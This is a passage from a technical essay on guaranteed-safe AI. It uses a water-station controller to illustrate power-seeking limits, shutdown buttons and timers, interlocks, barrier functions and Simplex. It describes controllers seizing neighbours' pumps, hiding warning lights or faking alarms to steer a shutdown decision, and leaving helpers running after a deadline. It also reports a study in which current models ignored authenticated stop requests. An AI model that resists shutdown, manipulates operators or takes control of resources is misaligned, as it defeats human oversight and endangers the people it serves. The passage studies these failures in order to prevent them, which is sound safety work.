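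*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists three further limitations of AUP: the designer has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to set the penalty weight λ, and gets no guarantee about how often violations occur. The paper's successor to AUP replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. After each step, it adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ measures the harm observed, α is the acceptable average and η sets the speed of adjustment, so the penalty rises after a failure and falls after safe steps. In a modified coding benchmark, weaker overseers used this method to restrain a stronger agent that had been deliberately misaligned, and the rate of violations stayed close to the target. The guarantee covers a long-run average, so it suits frequent, minor errors but offers little protection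 against a takeover, which has to succeed only once.

### Dalrymple's five conditions

In 2023, Dalrymple proposed to remove the incentive to seek power by changing how the specification scores a plan. He set five conditions:

1. The score depends on the whole trajectory, including the AI's actions. If only the final state counted, a good enough end could justify any means.
2. The score has a minimum and a maximum. It can simply be 1 if no catastrophe occurs and 0 if one does.
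3. The plan gets no credit for raising the probability of success above a reasonable level, such as 98%.
4. The plan loses points if the world diverges from the status quo, meaning the course of events in which no powerful AI acts.
5. The world model treats human decisions with a high degree of Knightian uncertainty, so it doesn't predict a single course of human behaviour.

The cap on probability works like the council's threshold for F, because extra power brings no further benefit once the plan reaches the cap. The table shows the cap's effect at the station over a year.

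| Policy | Probability of avoiding F | Probability credited |
|---|---|---|
| Repair in D | 99.04% | 98% |
| Repair in D and seize the neighbours' pumps | 99.90% | 98% |
| Keep pumping in D | 84% | 84% |
| Keep pumping in D and seize the neighbours' pumps | 98.3% | 98% |

A controller that repairs faults gains nothing by also seizing the neighbours' pumps, but it could seize the pumps instead of repairing the faults. If repairs cost money and commands to the pumps are nearly free, this may be the cheapest way to earn full credit.

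The cap also has to be low enough for the AI to reach by modest means. A cap of 99.9% would again give the AI a reason to take over. A cap of 98% a year is reasonable for a task such as supplying water without interruption, but far too low for avoiding catastrophe, since a yearly risk of 2% adds up to about 45% over thirty years.

The divergence penalty applies to both policies that seize pumps, because the neighbours would otherwise have run them. But used alone, the penalty gives the AI a reason to make its forecast come true. Suppose the model predicts that the town will use 10,000 cubic metres of water on Saturday, but the residents might hold a festival and use 12,000. The controller can keep divergence at zero by preventing the festival.

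Knightian uncertainty about people is meant to remove that reason. Dalrymple doesn't give a formula, but one way to make the idea exact is to let h stand for a possible pattern of human behaviour and H for the set of all such patterns in the model. The penalty for a policy π is then

max over h in H of d(τ(π, h), τ₀(h)),

where τ(π, h) is the trajectory under the policy, τ₀(h) is the status quo with the same human behaviour, and d is a measure of distance. If the residents want a festival, the status quo now contains one. Leaving them alone gives a divergence of zero whether they want a festival or not. Preventing it gives a divergence of 2,000 cubic metres in the case where they do, and the maximum picks out that case. The AI does best by not interfering.

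This works only if H contains enough possibilities. If the engineers leave the festival out of H, the verifier considers no case in which the status quo includes a festival, so the controller incurs no penalty for a policy that would prevent one.

### The objection that divergence is undefined

The researcher Wei Dai raised the example of AI-powered propaganda that leaves people effectively insane. He doubted that anyone could specify this catastrophe without first settling what people value or what counts as good reasoning. Dalrymple replied that the divergence penalty and the uncertainty about human behaviour would steer the search away from plans that use propaganda, unless someone deliberately removed those safeguards. Wei Dai then asked how Dalrymple would define divergence. The many things an AI has to do to achieve its goals all have butterfly effects on the future, and the specification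 must allow these effects while still forbidding propaganda.

The objection is strong. If the controller repairs a pump at seven in the morning, someone showers earlier, catches a different bus and meets different people. Within a few years, the town may contain different children. A distance d that counted every detail would penalize the repair and a takeover similarly. A distance that counted only a few features would allow the repair, but the engineers would have to choose those features. They face the same choice when they define reversibility, and a planner can again damage whatever they leave out. To cover propaganda, they would need a feature that separates manipulation from ordinary information, which was the problem Wei Dai started with.

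Another commenter suggested *path-specific objectives* in place of the penalty. The verifier sets certain variables in the world model to their status quo values and computes the score in this modified model. At the station, it would fix the neighbours' pumps at the settings their own operators would have chosen and then compute the home district's risk. The takeover no longer improves the score, since the computed yearly risk is 0.96% with or without it. The controller also has no reason to make the neighbours behave as forecast, because their actual behaviour does not affect the score.

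This is a neat solution when engineers know which variables the AI should have no reason to control, a condition the commenter stated. It removes an incentive but forbids nothing, so the controller may still disturb the neighbours' pumps by accident or for some other benefit. If the controller drains the neighbours' reservoir to raise the pressure at home, the score will also miss the damage, because the modified model fixes the reservoir at its status quo level. The engineers could use the modified model to score the task and the ordinary model to check a separate harm bound, which would count the neighbours' dry taps.

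### Limits that engineers can check now

Engineers can already verify limits on spending, tool calls, running time and the number of helpers if all of these pass through a gateway and the most that each action can use is known. Limits on computing power are feasible where the operator controls the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that allocates a data centre's machines among customers, with legal caps on computing power in its specification and secured hardware in its world model. They also list chips that can provably be throttled remotely, or are provably restricted to one location, among the easier early projects because neither requires a complex specification.

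No comparable check exists for power in general. POWER and AUP need a list of goals and a model small enough to solve, and a divergence penalty needs a distance measure that nobody has defined for a whole society. Engineers can instead list particular sources of power, such as pumps, bank accounts, passwords and copies of the AI, and limit each one. The rule "Never command a neighbour's pump" prevents the direct takeover without a theory of power, but it leaves open every route not on the list.

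The council must also protect the limits themselves. A controller that needs a larger budget can request one, and it can make a good argument for a new pump in a single message. The specification can require a vote before any limit rises, but this gives little protection if the councillors rely on the controller's own report of how much the station needs.

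## Guaranteed stopping and bounded tasks

The council can also limit how long its controller runs. A time limit has one advantage over a limit on money or pumps: it can take effect by default, so that the controller stops unless people decide to renew it. But "stopping" can mean at least four things:

- *halting*: the program finishes after finitely many steps;
- *meeting a deadline*: the task is over by a set time, such as hour 720;
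- *obeying a stop request*: the system stops when an authorised person tells it to;
- *ending its effects*: nothing that the system started continues afterwards.

None of the first three properties guarantees the one after it. The station's scheduling program can halt every hour with a list of pump settings, while the software that calls it runs forever. A controller that always stops at hour 720 may ignore an operator who tells it to stop at hour 200. Even if a controller stops as soon as it is told to, it may already have ordered a tonne of chlorine that arrives next week.

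No system can literally end all its effects, so engineers have to list the ones that must end, such as running programs, open orders and standing commands to pumps. Similarly, they have to choose which features a reversible act must restore.

### Proving that a loop ends

Suppose a program tests five water samples four times each. Let x be the number of samples left and r the number of further tests that the current sample needs after the next one. They start at 5 and 3. While x is above 0, the program runs one test and then updates the numbers:

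- if r is above 0, it lowers r by 1;
- if r is 0, it lowers x by 1 and sets r back to 3.

To prove that the loop ends, a verifier can use a *ranking function*, which gives each state of the program a whole number that never drops below zero and falls on every pass. The sum 4x + r works here. Each pass either lowers r by 1 or lowers x by 1 and raises r by 3. In the second case 4x falls by 4, so the sum falls by 1 either way. Neither x nor r would work alone, because x usually stays the same and r sometimes rises. The sum starts at 23 and is 3 when the loop ends, so the program makes exactly 20 passes. If no test takes longer than ten minutes, the proof also shows that the loop ends within 200 minutes.

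Now suppose a failed test makes the program restart the sample. An unlucky run could go on forever, so no ranking function exists. The verifier can instead look for a *ranking supermartingale*, a score that never drops below zero and falls by at least a fixed amount *on average* at each step. The certificate for a harm bound needs only a total that doesn't rise on average.

For hourly repair at the station, one such score is 1.2 for D and 0 for every other state. After an hour of repair in D, the average score is 0.0999 × 1.2, or about 0.12, so it has fallen by more than 1. A repair therefore takes at most 1.2 hours on average (the true figure is 1.11), and the probability of repairing forever is zero.

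This proof doesn't guarantee that a repair succeeds, because the repair loop also ends when the station enters F. An average repair time also doesn't limit how long any one repair can take. On its own, an average of 1.2 hours shows only that at most 20% of repairs last six hours or more, while the station's table gives a probability of about one in 100,000.

### Programs that nobody can check

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If someone had a checker that could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts otherwise, so the prediction is always wrong. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, including whether a program ever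 outputs a harmful command.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) conclude that developers should build AI from parts that provably halt instead of trying to check arbitrary systems afterwards. They represent alignment by a judge, a function that accepts or rejects each output given the input. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts. Its developers can then run the judge on every output and replace any that it rejects with a default that it accepts.

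Loops can break this guarantee. A language model produces text one token at a time and might never produce the token that ends it, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues recommend a global step counter or a design that forces the system into a final state it cannot leave.

The advice about counters is sound, but the paper's title overstates the result. Melo and colleagues themselves state that halting does not guarantee alignment. Halting makes alignment decidable, but deciding it can still require checking every possible input, and a 300-bit input has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms. The judge is also a safety specification, which they assume someone has already written.

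They also suggest a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for running time, until the penalty outweighs any possible reward. A system that maximises this function has a reason to stop, but a counter outside the system works whatever the system maximises.

Real computers have finite memory, so a verifier could in principle check all their states. Melo and colleagues argue that this would require a far larger computer, whose own properties would then need checking. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can infallibly, completely and tractably certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI over the class of all finite hardware configurations.

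Guaranteed-safe AI doesn't need a verifier that recognises every safe program. The verifier can return "not proven", and the council then runs a different controller. Engineers can also write a controller so that its proof is easy to find, as with the 20-pass loop. These theorems therefore don't rule out proving that a particular controller stops. They do suggest that if developers train a system without regard to proof, the verifier will often return "not proven".

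### The shutdown button

Stopping on request is harder to guarantee than stopping by a deadline if the system can influence whether anyone makes the request. "Whenever an operator presses the button, the controller stops within an hour" is a strict safety property, and a monitor can check it. But a controller can also satisfy it by preventing anyone from pressing the button.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this problem in a three-step model in which the agent acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's utility comes from its ordinary task. If they do, the agent gets a fixed utility c for shutting down, and the difficulty is in choosing c.

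Suppose a normal month at the station is worth 100 to the controller if nobody presses the button. The controller can run the station honestly, hide a warning light so that the operators worry less, or fake an alarm so that they worry more. Either trick lowers the value of an uninterrupted month to 99. The last three columns give the controller's expected utility for three values of c.

| Controller's choice | Chance of a press | c = 50 | c = 100 | c = 150 |
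|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the station honestly | 20% | **90** | **100** | 110 |
| Hide a warning light | 5% | 96.6 | 99.1 | 101.6 |
| Fake an alarm | 95% | 52.5 | 99.95 | 147.5 |

At c = 50 the controller does best by hiding the light, and at c = 150 by faking the alarm. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent will accept a small loss to make a press less likely if it can and c is low enough, or to make a press more likely if it can and c is high enough. The agent might even deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press the button.

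At c = 100, the controller does best by being honest, because shutting down is then worth exactly as much as carrying on. But if the controller discovers a way to make an uninterrupted month worth 110, a c of 100 is too low and it again does better by hiding the light. An indifferent controller also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that obeys the button, leaves pressing it to people, builds only helpers that also obey, and otherwise does its job. None of the utility functions they examined met all these conditions.

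Later work has clarified the problem and proposed ways round it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single discounted reward can secure the whole list of corrigible behaviours across a broad class of environments, and proposes ranked objectives instead. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal that is meant to make an agent pursuing it accept updates, even if the agent knows that it exists and can be switched off. Another idea is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such a controller would prefer a clean month to a dirty one but would have no preference between a month and a week, and a small bonus for the longer run would not change that.

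*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the requirement depend on the circumstances, because the right response to a stop request may vary with them. It also drops the condition that an agent must never cause such a request. If a system's actions are about to lead to a catastrophe, people may want the system to encourage a stop request.

### Stop requests to current models

These theorems concern ideal agents that maximise a utility function, which today's language models are not. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven current models respond to stop requests inserted into recorded sessions of software work. The requests took six forms, including a plain order to stop, an emergency elsewhere and a warning that the token budget was nearly used up. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator.

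The models failed to stop in roughly 1% to 4% of cases, depending on where the tasks came from, and no model stopped in every case. Some confirmed the signature and continued anyway, often explaining that the task took priority or was almost finished. One treated the budget warning, which included an order to terminate, as a reason to finish faster.

Without the signature check, most of the models failed to stop much more often. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the models read while working. The models that most readily obeyed unsigned requests from the operator tended to obey these too. A water controller that halts whenever someone plants a sentence in a data file would endanger the town, so the specification has to state who may stop the system and how the system checks their authority.

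The tests measure whether a model stops when told, but not whether it would try to prevent people from telling it to stop. For now, operators can usually end an agent's process without the model's cooperation, and Soares and colleagues agree that simple agents are easy to switch off. The problem they describe arises when an agent is capable enough to disable the switch or persuade people not to use it.

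### The shutdown timer

In 2022, Dalrymple proposed a *shutdown timer*, which replaces the button with a fixed shutdown time. In later comments (as davidad), he explains that the system's reward does not depend on anything that happens after the timer expires. The system therefore gains no reward by persuading people to let it continue.

Suppose the controller earns between 0 and 1 point for each of 720 hours of work. At hour 720, a final check leaves the score unchanged if the controller has shut down and subtracts 720C points if it hasn't, where C is a number above 1. Nothing after the check affects the score.

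1. If the controller is still running at the check with probability q, it loses 720Cq points on average.
2. Total earnings from the task lie between 0 and 720, so staying on can gain it at most 720 points.
3. If some policy is certain to shut down in time, the best policy therefore has q of at most 1/C.

With C at 1,000, an optimal controller misses the deadline at most one time in a thousand.

The timer avoids the button's problem because hour 720 arrives whatever the controller does, while a button press depends on people the controller can influence. The controller also gains nothing by tampering with its clock, provided the penalty depends on the real time. If it set the clock back, it would still be running at the real hour 720 and would lose the points.

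This solution gives up control during the 720 hours, because operators cannot adjust the timer and the controller may resist being stopped early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the operators will stop it at the outset, and blocking them would take one hour of its working time. With 720 hours ahead, it would lose 72 hours on average if it didn't block them, so it gains by doing so. With a two-hour timer, the average loss would be only 0.2 hours, less than the hour needed to block them. Short timers also make it less worthwhile to seize the neighbours' pumps, since the controller would have to recoup the effort of a takeover before the deadline.

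If C is very large and no method of shutting down is completely certain, the controller may go to great lengths to make its own shutdown more certain, for instance by destroying the circuit that could restart it. A threshold helps here, as it does for contamination. The council can require a 99.9% chance of stopping on time and give no credit for a higher one.

### What happens after the deadline

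The calculation describes the best policy for the stated objective, but training may produce a system that pursues something else. Such a system could stop on time throughout training and then keep running in the town. Davidad's answer is formal verification. The timer is part of the score that guides the search for a policy, and the verifier must then prove that the resulting policy will stop. This is a good answer when such a proof exists, but the guarantee then comes from the proof. The timer helps by steering the search towards policies for which a proof is possible.

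The controller may also leave something running after it stops. It could start a second program with no timer, or promise a supplier control of the pumps next year in return for cheap parts today. Its objective doesn't penalize that promise, because it doesn't count anything that happens next year. Engineers can require every helper to expire no later than the system that started it, and can count the controller as shut down only when all its helpers are. Neither rule covers a bargain with an outside party, such as the supplier, who has no shutdown deadline.

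Harm that arrives after the deadline is the most awkward case. Because nothing after the deadline counts, the controller has no reason to resist it, but it also has nothing to lose by neglecting the filters in its last week. A separate harm bound that also counts later contamination would rule out that neglect.

However, adding the bound brings back some incentive to affect what happens after hour 720. A policy might satisfy the bound by arranging, before that hour, to influence the station afterwards. The rule about helpers blocks the obvious way of doing this, and requiring the policy to hand over a station with filters in good condition reduces the need for it.

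### Somewhere safe to stop

The 48-hour reserve tank limits how long the station can stand still after the timer expires. If the engineers need three days to verify the controller again and start at the deadline, they finish a day too late. Starting a day earlier would help only if the tank is full at the deadline and the new proof succeeds.

A stopping guarantee has to cover the state in which the system stops and whatever takes over from it. In the self-driving car that Dalrymple and colleagues use as an example, the backup has a narrower specification than the main system and a world model with weaker assumptions. It might only have to stop the car without hitting anything, while assuming less about what other drivers will do. A backup that used the main system's traffic model would be of little use if that model were wrong.

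At the station, the backup could be a fixed pumping schedule that ignores the demand forecast. It has to work from any state in which the main controller might hand over, including D, and keep running until a crew arrives. If it had its own 48-hour limit and the nearest crew were three days away, it would stop before they arrived and leave the station without a controller.

With a backup in place, the council can renew the controller for one fixed period at a time, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, and switch to the backup whenever a new proof is not ready. This suits work that divides into periods, such as supplying a town with water month by month. In Dalrymple's own design, the main AI agents run for a matter of days, after which human operators decide whether to redeploy them. Narrower agents, which carry out individual tasks, have much shorter time limits, and the main agent decides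 automatically whether to reuse them.

Renewal can bring the button problem back through training. If developers reward the controller's behaviour in its first month for results in its second, the controller gains from being renewed and so has a reason to influence the council's decision. Davidad accepts that the pause between periods has to prevent this, so that no reward from after the pause shapes the system's behaviour before it.

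The council also has to be able to refuse renewal in practice. If the backup delivers half as much water as the main controller, the council will be under pressure to renew on weak evidence, and that pressure will grow as the town needs more water.

### Hardware that expires

A time limit can also be built into the hardware. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building powerful AI and the infrastructure around it so that both provably satisfy requirements set by people. Dalrymple and colleagues take up its idea of time-limited or "mortal" hardware, which provably stops working after a set time, and count it among the easier early projects. Such hardware would stop a controller even if its training had gone wrong, because the limit doesn't depend on the software's objective.

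The proof has to extend to the physical device, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore start from simple components, such as sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof based on physics, and combine them into larger systems whose proofs rely on those of the components. If someone tampers with a component, it erases its secret cryptographic keys, so it can no longer identify itself to other machines.

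A remote kill switch, which is on the same list of early projects, lets operators stop the controller at any moment, but only if their signal gets through. An expiring chip stops without a signal, so cutting a cable can't keep the controller running. But the chip will expire on schedule even if the tank is low and the crew is away, so the backup has to run on separate hardware with a later expiry date. Copies of the controller on ordinary chips would keep running, so the engineers could build the pumps to accept commands only from hardware that expires.

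## Interlocks, safe operating limits and envelope protection

An *interlock* is a device that makes a dangerous action impossible unless some condition holds. A pump that accepts commands only from a chip with an expiry date has one. Engineers have used interlocks, operating limits and automatic overrides for decades, and on the railways for well over a century. Unlike most specifications proposed for AI, these safeguards have a record of successes and failures in use.

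### Interlocks

On a railway, a signaller sets the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or another, and then clears a signal to let the train go. If the points are halfway across, or another train has a route over the same track, a clear signal could cause a crash. The interlocking, once a frame of metal bars between the levers and now often a computer, keeps the signal at red in these cases. In simplified form, its rule for each signal is

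□ (signal clear → points locked ∧ track empty ∧ no conflicting route).

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a lift, which cannot move while its doors are open or open its doors while it is moving. At the pumping station, an interlock could let the chlorine pump run only while water is flowing past it, so that chlorine never collects in a pipe where the water is still.

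An interlock doesn't need to predict anything, because its condition concerns only the present. Interlocks work well on railways because the designers control every way of clearing a signal, and because refusing to clear one delays a train without endangering it. Railway engineers also design the equipment so that faults produce a stop signal. In a common design, a small current through the rails holds a relay closed. A train's wheels divert the current, which opens the relay and turns the signal red. A broken wire or a flat battery has the same effect.

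### A limit and an earlier setting

Temperature, pressure and water level keep changing after someone reacts to them, so a single limit is not enough. The US rule on technical specifications for nuclear reactors, 10 CFR 50.36, distinguishes two values. A *safety limit* bounds an important variable to protect the physical barriers that contain radioactivity, and operators who exceed it must shut the reactor down. A *limiting safety system setting* is the value at which automatic protection acts, and the operator must choose it so that the protection corrects the problem before the variable reaches the safety limit. The rule also requires *limiting conditions for operation*, which specify the minimum working equipment the plant needs to run safely.

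Engineers can calculate the earlier setting from the worst case. Suppose raw water enters a treatment tank at the station, and the tank overflows at 4 m. The inlet can raise the level by at most 1 m an hour, and its valve takes 12 minutes to respond. A monitor reads the level every six minutes with an error of up to 5 cm. In the worst case, nobody draws any water, so the level can rise 10 cm between readings and another 20 cm while the valve responds. The gauge may also read 5 cm too low. The monitor therefore has to close the valve when the gauge reads 3.65 m.

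This calculation uses the maximum inflow and assumes nothing about who or what operates the valve, so the setting is equally valid for a clerk, a timer or an AI. With this setting, the controller can no longer freely use the top 35 cm of the tank. A faster valve would recover up to 20 cm of that.

### States that are already lost

A tank at 3.9 m with its inlet fully open has not overflowed, but it will if nobody draws water in the next few minutes. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that satisfies the limits now, from a *safe set*, in which a given controller can keep the system indefinitely. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside any safe set because braking can no longer prevent the crash.

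If a car is at distance d from a wall, moves at speed v and can brake at a rate a, the constraint set is d ≥ 0 and the safe set is d ≥ v²/(2a). At 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop. A rule that only forbids hitting the wall permits the car to keep that speed until it is 20 m away, which is too close to stop in time.

A set of states is *forward invariant* under a controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. It is *controlled invariant* if some available controller makes it forward invariant. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) stresses the difference because a set can be controlled invariant even when the controller in use lets the system leave it. The largest controlled invariant part of the constraint set, called the *viability kernel*, contains all the states from which the system can still stay within the limits.

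### The barrier condition

Let x be the state, let h be a smooth function with h(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x is in the safe set, and let ḣ be its rate of change over time. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that, under some technical conditions, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point on its boundary.

That condition is awkward to use, since it places no restriction on the controller inside the set. The tank could fill at full speed until the water touched 4 m, at which point the inflow would have to stop at once. Some later methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which would stop the level from ever rising. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain a condition between the two. The function h is a *control barrier function* if in every state x the controller has some available input u for which

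ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Any controller that always chooses such inputs, and varies them smoothly enough, keeps the system in the safe set. Ames and colleagues also state a converse for closed and bounded sets. If any suitable controller can keep the system in such a set, then h is a control barrier function there, so the existence of such inputs is no stricter a requirement than safety itself.

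Suppose the station replaces its slow valve with one that responds instantly. Let x be the water level in metres, u the inflow (0 to 1 m per hour) and q the outflow (0 to 0.4 m per hour). To prevent an overflow, let h(x) = 4 − x and α(h) = 0.5h.

1. The level changes at the rate u − q, so ḣ = q − u.
2. The barrier condition is q − u ≥ −0.5(4 − x).
3. The condition has to hold for every possible outflow, and the worst case is q = 0. The inflow must therefore satisfy u ≤ 0.5(4 − x).

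| Level | Largest inflow allowed | Inflow when the controller asks for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.0 m an hour | 0.8 m an hour |
| 3 m | 0.5 m an hour | 0.5 m an hour |
| 3.8 m | 0.1 m an hour | 0.1 m an hour |
| 4 m | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows a *safety filter*, which passes on the allowed input closest to the one requested. If the controller always requests the maximum and nobody draws water, the gap between the water level and 4 m halves about every 83 minutes but never closes. If a modelling error lets the level reach 4.1 m, the condition requires it to fall by at least 0.05 m an hour. The filter then brings the level back towards 4 m, provided that enough water can leave the tank.

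The tank also has a lower limit of 1 m, below which the pumps would suck in air. The same steps, with the highest outflow as the worst case, give u ≥ 0.4 − 0.5(x − 1). At 1 m the inflow must be at least 0.4 m an hour, which a clear inlet can supply. If debris reduces the inlet's maximum to 0.3 m an hour, no available inflow satisfies the condition at 1 m, and the range from 1 m to 4 m is no longer controlled invariant. The engineers must then either let the filter control the outflow too or accept a weaker guarantee.

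### Envelope protection

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The *envelope* is the region of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft flies safely. Envelope protection changes or resists commands that would take the aircraft outside it, such as one to raise the nose so far that the wings stall. The 777, Boeing's first full fly-by-wire airliner, has envelope protection in all axes, according to Buus, McLees and colleagues (1995).

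Boeing and Airbus differ on whether pilots should be able to override envelope protection. A Boeing 777 pilot can exceed the limits by applying more force to the controls, whereas an Airbus's computers in normal mode enforce the limits however hard the pilot pulls. Boeing's choice makes sense when the pilot may have information the computers lack. It is much harder to justify for an AI controller, because limits that the AI could override would be only advisory.

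Airbus's envelope protection depends on working equipment. *Flight Control Laws*, an unsigned guide, describes normal law and two reduced modes, alternate law and direct law. The type of failure determines which reduced mode applies. In direct law, the pilot flies without envelope protection. The designers evidently thought it better to have no protection than protection based on bad data.

### Simplex

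A barrier filter can adjust a command slightly, but the *Simplex* arrangement replaces the whole controller. Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, questioned the common belief that building software in several different ways makes a system robust. The alternative he presented is to use a simple component to keep a complex one under control. Simplex has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but comes without guarantees;
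- a simple safety controller, which engineers have verified;
- a decision module, which chooses between them.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

The switching rule depends on the *recoverable set* R, a set of states within the system's limits that the safety controller can keep the system from ever leaving. The decision module lets the complex controller continue only if the system will still be in R at the next check. A common way to ensure this, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink R by a margin based on the system's maximum rate of change and the time between checks.

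If the treatment tank has the slow valve again and an accurate gauge, its safety controller could be a float switch that opens the inlet below 2 m and closes it above 3 m. During the valve's 12-minute delay, the level can rise by 0.2 m or fall by 0.08 m. The switch can therefore keep the tank within its limits from any starting level between 1.08 m and 3.8 m, whatever state the valve is in. A margin for one more six-minute interval narrows this range to between 1.12 m and 3.7 m, where the AI may operate the inlet freely.

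The proof covers the float switch and the decision module but doesn't need to cover the AI. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This is a large advantage for AI, because developers update their models often.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that engineers also need a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI regains control as soon as the level drops below 3.7 m, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the valve. A *latched* design keeps the safety controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the level falling to 2.5 m or a person approving the switch.

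The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes the safety controller or the decision module, which ends the guarantee. R is also hard to calculate for a complicated system. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching logic can be only as good as the description of the region from which the backup can recover. If engineers know that region only roughly, they have to assume it is small, and the backup takes over more often than necessary.

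In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevent collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though they sometimes produce unsafe commands. The backup could then be an AI too, which would help where nobody can write a simple controller, but the checks would still need a good model of the system.

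### A record of success in fighter aircraft

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

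The system repeatedly predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the predicted path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes over, then returns control once the aircraft is clear. Because it checks during flight whether each state is recoverable, nobody has to write down the whole safe set beforehand.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin and NASA. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and estimates that it can prevent 98% of such F-16 crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto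 GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. These figures come from the system's developers. The individual saves are more convincing, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed. The system went into service on the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy is set to install it too, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

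The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Interference could cause pilots to lose the system's protection entirely, since one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Pilots can switch off the whole system or interrupt a recovery. The system also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling and whenever equipment it depends on has failed.

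The designers therefore measured how long the system could wait before intervening. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

### A failure on Qantas Flight 72

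On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data and inertial reference units began sending data with false spikes. Some of the spikes were in the readings for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls when this angle is too high, so the flight control computers pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report. A second, milder dive followed within minutes, and the crew landed safely at Learmonth in Western Australia.

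The designers had anticipated false spikes. After rejecting one, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, but this method could not handle a second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft.

The protection was designed to keep the true angle of attack within limits, but it could act only on the measured angle. If a gauge's error never exceeds a known size, engineers can subtract that maximum error from the limit, as with the 5 cm at the tank. This doesn't work when a failed sensor may report any value, so they need several sensors and a method for deciding which to trust. They also have to verify that method.

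The accident also shows that a protective action can cause harm. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a *missed detection*, in which the monitor fails to act on a real danger, from a *false alarm*, in which it acts when there is no danger. False alarms from a lift door are acceptable because passengers can take the stairs, but much less so in an aircraft. At the tank, a gauge stuck at 3.9 m would keep the inlet closed until the pumps ran dry. A specification for protective equipment must therefore limit both kinds of error.

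### What the templates assume

Engineers could protect the tank, the car and the fighter because each had a few variables that instruments could measure, such as height above the ground, a single number whose meaning nobody disputes. Engineers also knew the dynamics well enough to bound them. Water can enter the tank no faster than the inlet allows, and a computer can predict the path of an F-16 that pulls up. Every state in which the protection might act also had a fallback within reach, such as a closed valve, a stationary car or a climbing aircraft.

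The mathematics does not supply the right h, the correct physical limits or a safe state to reach. If h measures the wrong thing, a filter will keep it above zero even if people come to harm. If the inlet can deliver 2 m an hour instead of 1, the 3.65 m setting is too high. A recoverable set is empty if the safety controller has no safe state to reach, which is a serious problem for systems that cannot safely stop.

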